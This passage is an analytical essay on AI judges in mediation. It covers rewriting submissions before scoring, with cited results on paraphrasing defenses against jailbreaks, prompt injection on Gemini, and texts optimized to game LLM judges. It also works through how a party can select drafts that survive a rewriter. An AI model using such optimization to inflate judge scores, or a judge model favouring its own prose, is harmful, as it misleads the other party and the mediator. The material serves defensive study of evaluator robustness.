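It is weaker where the published criteria do not fully determine the score. The applicants in the loan simulations knew all six facts that the bank's rule used, such as available credit and length of credit history. They lacked only the weights and the cut-off, but keeping these secret still led the bank to refuse many good applicants. The harm was greatest for people who could observe few others. A client who knows that clarity and evidence both count, but not how much, is in a similar position when deciding how to use 800 words. Publishing the weights and some scored examples would help, although the examples would also help a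 contractor identify the judge.

Public criteria also don't let a party challenge a particular score. Suppose the contractor wrote its drafts with the same model that the mediator uses as a judge, and the model gives higher scores to its own prose. The client would have a good objection but no way to know it. An independent auditor who knew which model was used could test it for this bias and publish the results, but those would only show how the judge behaves in general. To contest one decision, the client would need the reasons for it, and detailed reasons would also help a party build a substitute judge.

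The American Arbitration Association lets parties rehearse on the simulator but never shows them the AI's analysis of their real case. This is nearly the reverse of publishing the criteria and keeping the judge secret. Open rehearsal reduces the advantage that a firm with hundreds of claims has over a client with one, but it also makes errors specific to the system easier to find.

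## Rewriting submissions before they are judged

A mediator can change the text that the judge reads, rather than changing the judge through secrecy or rotation. Both sides file their statements as usual. A second model, the rewriter, then restates each one in plain prose, using the same instructions and the same target format and length. The mediator's judge scores only the restatements. If the contractor's draft won because its headings or tone raised a model's score, rewriting should remove that advantage.

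The rewriting can be light or drastic. Suppose the contractor's chosen draft has a bold heading, "Delay", followed by the sentence in the first row:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | The client changed the plans not once but twice, and, as the signed change orders make abundantly clear, those changes alone added a full 12 days. |
| Light paraphrase | The client altered the plans two times, and the signed change orders plainly show that this alone cost 12 whole days. |
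| Style removed | The client changed the plans twice. The signed change orders show that this added 12 days. |
| List of claims and evidence | Claim: the client's changes added 12 days. Evidence: two signed change orders. |

A light paraphrase replaces the words but keeps much of the emphasis. Style removal also strips out the emphasis and formatting. The list keeps only the contractor's claims and the support it offers for them.

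### Wording and content

A judge can overrate a draft because of its wording (length, formatting and tone) or its content (which facts the contractor stresses or leaves out, and how it frames them). Rewriting can remove errors caused by wording but mostly leaves those caused by content.

In the example, the work finished three weeks late, and the change orders account for 12 days of that. None of the four versions mentions the other nine days. The contractor left them out, and a rewriter that works only from the contractor's statement can't add them. If a rewriter took them from the file, it would be adding an argument for the client.

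The draft that cites a building standard is harder to classify. A faithful paraphrase must keep the citation, so the judge may still score the draft higher for it. But a list of claims and evidence could read "Claim: the floor is within tolerance. Evidence: a building standard, no measurement", which makes the missing measurement easy to see. Lists also make the two sides easier to compare. If the client claims 21 days of delay and the contractor explains 12, a judge given both lists can detect that nine days remain unexplained.

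Some of a submission's merit is also in its presentation. The contractor's draft that set each change order beside the delay it caused was better than the other drafts. A rewriter that arranges every statement this way gives the client the same benefit, so the contractor loses an advantage it had earned. A mediator who wants to compare the cases rather than the writing may not mind.

In the worked example with one outside judge and 16 drafts, the contractor gained 1.87 units on the mediator's judge, of which 0.62 was overstatement. If half the variance of every error, shared or private, came from wording, and rewriting removed all of that half without changing merit, the overstatement would fall to 0.31 units, or from about 0.37 points to 0.19 on the 0-to-10 scale. If the errors were all in the content, rewriting would not reduce the overstatement.

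### Where the defense comes from

Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, proposed paraphrasing as a defense for chatbots. They adapted it from image recognition, where a defender can pass a picture through a second model that redraws it. They tested it against attacks that add a string of near-gibberish to a harmful request to make a chatbot comply. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 paraphrased each request before it reached the chatbot.

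The defense cut the attack's success rate against the small open model Vicuna from 79% to 5%, the same as with no attack. Against Guanaco, it cut the rate from 96% to 33%, close to the 31% with no attack. Alpaca complied with 95% of the harmful requests even without an attack, so it had few refusals for the defense to restore.

Paraphrasing honest requests lowered the chatbots' performance by about 10%, and by 15% for Guanaco. This may have been partly because GPT-3.5 occasionally answered a request instead of paraphrasing it. The researchers also capped each paraphrase at 100 tokens, which would be far too short for an 800-word statement.

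These attacks were easy to defend against because a paraphraser naturally drops a meaningless string. The contractor's draft, however, is ordinary prose, and a good paraphraser should preserve its meaning.

### Google's tests on planted instructions

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested the defense against both kinds of text in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. The attackers planted instructions in material that Google's Gemini 2.0 retrieved for a user, to try to make it leak a passport number. The next table gives the success rates of the best attack text of each type. The last column shows the results for text that the attackers had adapted to the paraphrasing.

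| Attack text | No defense | Paraphrasing | Paraphrasing, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly random tokens | 99% | 18% | 5% |
| Ordinary language, first method | 97% | 53% | 31% |
| Ordinary language, second method | 100% | 77% | 95% |

Paraphrasing stopped most of the random strings but far fewer of the attacks in ordinary language. When the attackers adapted to the defense, the strongest attack became nearly as successful as it had been with no defense, but the other two became weaker. The researchers suspect that the defense made it harder for the attackers to identify which changes helped. A defender should therefore use the higher figure in the last two columns for each attack.

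The same defense had worked much better on Gemini 1.5. On the smaller version of that model, it cut the success rate of one attack from 98% to 1%, another from 84% to 0%, and the third from 82% to 40%. A mediator who changes the judge would have to test the rewriter again.

Paraphrasing did not lower the average quality score for honest texts in this test. When the smaller Gemini 1.5 summarized 1,000 emails without planted instructions, the average was 0.287 without paraphrasing and 0.305 with it, a small difference relative to the spread of the scores. The researchers warn that texts with many details could lose more and that their emails may not have tested this. Their warning applies to mediation statements full of dates and amounts.

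The defense requires one more model call per text. It also adds a delay, because the main model can't start until the paraphrase is ready. The delay matters in a chatbot but hardly at all in a written mediation.

### Tests on texts optimized for a judge

The contractor's draft only has to score a little higher, unlike a planted command, which either works or fails. Yang and colleagues ran a test closer to the contractor's case. They had a helper model strip the style from chatbot answers, both honest ones and ones optimized for high scores, before a judge scored them from 1 to 9.

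| Benchmark | Answers | Original score | After style removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | Honest | 6.35 | 6.29 |
| AlpacaEval | Optimized | 8.55 | 6.67 |
| Arena-Hard | Honest | 6.09 | 5.45 |
| Arena-Hard | Optimized | 8.50 | 5.51 |

Style removal cut the optimized answers' lead from 2.20 points to 0.38 on the first benchmark and from 2.41 to 0.06 on the second. When the judge compared pairs of answers instead, it eliminated about 95% or more of the lead on both benchmarks.

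Correcting the scores statistically takes less computation than rewriting, but it failed completely. The researchers estimated how much features such as length and headings added to each score and subtracted that amount. The optimized AlpacaEval answers still scored 8.57, or 8.48 with a more flexible version that used 18 features. Unlike a statistical correction, rewriting can remove features nobody has thought to measure.

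The honest answers lost 0.06 points on AlpacaEval and 0.64 on Arena-Hard. If both sides' statements lose the same amount, the comparison between them doesn't change, but a mediator with a fixed pass mark would have to lower that mark. Yang and colleagues think rewriting is effective in some simple settings, but they warn that it can distort normal answers and suppress style that deserves credit. They also think it is inappropriate for tasks such as reviewing papers.

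These are large reductions, but the test favored the defense in two ways. First, the optimization was supposed to change only style, so nearly all of the lead was the kind that rewriting can remove, whereas the contractor's 16 drafts also differ in which facts they stress. Second, nobody had adapted the answers to withstand rewriting.

Kaneko (2026), in *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, got a weaker result with automated peer review. Kaneko reworded the abstracts of rejected research papers, optimizing them for a high review score. Three human annotators found that the new abstracts had almost the same meaning as the old ones. Scores rose by 1.5 to 1.8 points on the model used for the optimization and by 0.5 to 1.1 points on other reviewing models, which gives transfer ratios between 31% and 61%.

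Paraphrasing the optimized abstract again before review lowered the inflated score, but not to its original level. Kaneko also tried paraphrasing randomly chosen paragraphs from the rest of the paper, as a defender might do without knowing which part the author had optimized. This helped less, but the benefit grew as the number of paragraphs rose from one to ten. A mediator rewrites the whole statement, so it doesn't need to identify the optimized part.

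If the optimized abstracts kept their meaning, a thorough rewrite should have removed most of the gain. A light paraphrase may have left some of the favored phrasing, whereas the helper model in the chatbot experiment had instructions to remove the style. Small changes in content could also explain the difference, since the annotators' ratings for meaning were high but not perfect.

Kaneko didn't apply the defense to honest papers. In a separate comparison, plain paraphrases of the original abstracts scored 0.2 to 0.5 points above the originals at four conferences. The comparison used as many paraphrases per paper as the attack did, so if it kept the best of them, some of the rise is due to selection. Paraphrasing may still raise or lower the scores of honest texts.

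### How much survives in the content

None of these tests varied wording and content separately. Studies of self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor its own answers, come closer.

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had five models answer questions about long stories and articles and then judge pairs of answers, one of which was sometimes their own. They focused on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right. Replacing two words of the judge's own answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to prefer it. The same replacements had much less effect when a model judged other models' answers, so a loss of quality doesn't explain the result.

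They then had the judge paraphrase the rival answer, to put both answers in the judge's own style. The judge chose its own wrong answer more often than it had with no changes, although they had expected the bias to shrink further. With little difference in style left, the choice depended on which answer matched the judge's own reading of the text.

Wording still mattered in another test. The three stronger models became more likely to choose the rival's correct answer when the researchers paired it with an explanation the judge had written. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) retests this set-up and others, so later estimates of the bias may differ.

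In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), rewriting answers in a different style lowered one measure of self-preference from 2.0% to between 1.2% and 1.4% for a large Qwen judge, and from 8.4% to between 5.9% and 7.2% for a small one. Between 60% and 86% of the bias remained. These figures are only a rough guide, because some of the remaining bias may come from traces of the old wording rather than from content, and self-preference is only one of a judge's errors. Still, the assumption that half of the error comes from wording may overstate how much rewriting helps.

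### Choosing a draft that survives the rewriting

A contractor who expects the mediator to rewrite its statement can copy the procedure. It has its own model paraphrase each of the 16 drafts, scores the paraphrases, and files the original draft whose paraphrase scored highest. With the same variances as before, this is what each approach yields:

| Situation | Gain on the mediator's score | of which merit | of which overstatement |
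|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 1.87 | 1.25 | 0.62 |
| Mediator rewrites, contractor selects as before | 1.56 | 1.25 | 0.31 |
| Mediator rewrites, contractor selects on paraphrases | 1.80 | 1.44 | 0.36 |

The contractor recovers most of what it lost, mostly because the drafts it selects have more merit. Its judge no longer reacts to wording, so it is better at finding the draft with the best content. The overstatement also rises slightly, because the contractor now selects more strongly for errors that rewriting can't remove. On these assumptions, the mediator is still better off than without rewriting, even after the contractor adapts.

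The extra model calls cost the contractor a trivial amount compared with a $40,000 invoice. Paraphrasing each draft once raises the total from 32 calls to 48. Paraphrases vary from run to run, so a careful contractor might make five of each draft and average their scores, which takes 176 calls.

The advantages that survive rewriting come mostly from how a draft selects and presents facts. A draft that emphasizes the 12 days and omits the other nine, or that describes the uneven floor as a minor snag in a finished shop, will do well in any faithful paraphrase. Some wording survives too, since a rewriter has to copy names, figures and quotations. An untruthful party could invent facts, but the client can challenge those.

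The contractor's paraphraser may differ from the mediator's rewriter, and any differences will reduce the contractor's gain. Knowing the rewriter would help the contractor. Jain and colleagues showed that an attacker with full access to a paraphraser could get a harmful string through it intact, and they expected this to be much harder without access. The American Arbitration Association's Resolution Simulator already lets a party see how a similar system summarizes its case, so the party can use it to find out what a rewriter keeps.

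### What rewriting can damage

The most obvious harm is lost detail. If "the two change orders added 12 days" becomes "the client's changes caused some delay", the contractor loses its best fact. A judge may even score the vaguer version higher, as the reward models for news summaries did. The mediator can reduce the risk by requiring the rewriter to keep every date, amount and document reference, and by checking automatically that none are missing.

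Omissions may affect one side more than the other. A contractor with a lawyer files a statement that already resembles a list of claims, so rewriting will barely change it. The client may tell the story in the order it happened, with the important point in the middle of a paragraph about something else. Rewriting would help this client if it moved that point forward, but a poor rewriter would drop it.

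A rewriter also makes errors. It might soften one side's complaint, or turn "the contractor says the floor is within tolerance" into a plain statement that it is. These errors are a particular problem for a panel, because if five judges all read the same restatement, they share the rewriter's mistake. If a rewriter adds error with a variance of 0.2, using one rewriter for all five judges leaves the full 0.2 in the panel's score, while giving each judge a separate rewriter with independent errors leaves 0.04.

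A rewriter from another developer is a safer choice than the judge's own model, even though the mediator has already paid for the judge's model. In Mahbub and Feng's experiment, rewriting the rival answer so that both answers were in the judge's style made the judge's bias worse. Only the rival answer changed, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model restates both.

Shi and colleagues note that a paraphraser with stricter safety rules than the main model may also refuse to rewrite a text. That would rarely matter in a dispute over a floor, but someone in a harassment dispute may need to quote the threats they received.

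### Being heard in one's own words

Even a perfect restatement makes the hearing less fair to the parties. Suttle and Lillis cite a definition of a fair hearing that includes the right to present one's case and the right to a decision based only on material the parties could see and answer. A party whose statement the judge never reads has presented its case only in a limited sense. If the judge scores the restatements, both sides need to see both of them, or the score will depend on material that the parties could not answer.

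The same researchers argue that a judge "must be persuadable, but not unduly so". Rewriting submissions stops a judge from rewarding whoever writes best, but it can also weaken an argument that ought to persuade. For example, rewriting "we would have finished on time if you had answered our email" as a list of events might lose the causal claim.

Human mediators often restate what each side says, usually in more neutral language, and people rarely find this unfair. But the mediator has heard the original, and the party is there to correct the restatement. The restatement is also mainly meant to help the other side listen. An automated rewriter that replaces the original lacks these safeguards unless the mediator adds them.

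The simplest addition is to let each party approve its own restatement. The American Arbitration Association already does something similar in arbitrations. Its AI summarizes each party's claims, exhibits and legal authorities, and the parties confirm or edit the summary. They can then comment on further summaries before a human arbitrator decides the case. The association presents this as a check on accuracy, not as a defense against selected drafts. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) observes that parties often feel a judge or arbitrator did not properly understand their evidence or arguments, and that reviewing the summaries helps with this.

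But letting a party approve the rewrite gives it another chance to optimize. If the contractor can edit freely, it can put back the phrases that the rewriter took out, or run 16 versions of the edit through its own judge. The mediator could accept a correction only if the party cites a passage in the original statement to support it, and have the rewriter make the change.

Parties will also tend to correct only the mistakes that hurt them. Suppose the rewriter's mistakes shift a statement's score with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. A party that corrects every unfavorable mistake and none of the favorable ones then scores 0.12 points too high on average. The effect cancels if both sides do this equally well, but a client without a lawyer may not notice what the rewriter left out. Letting each side check the other's restatement against the original and challenge errors would catch many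 of the favorable mistakes.

The mediator can also read both original statements and use the restatements only for the AI's scores. A person then hears each party in its own words, and the AI judge has less style to reward. Reading two 800-word statements takes about ten minutes.
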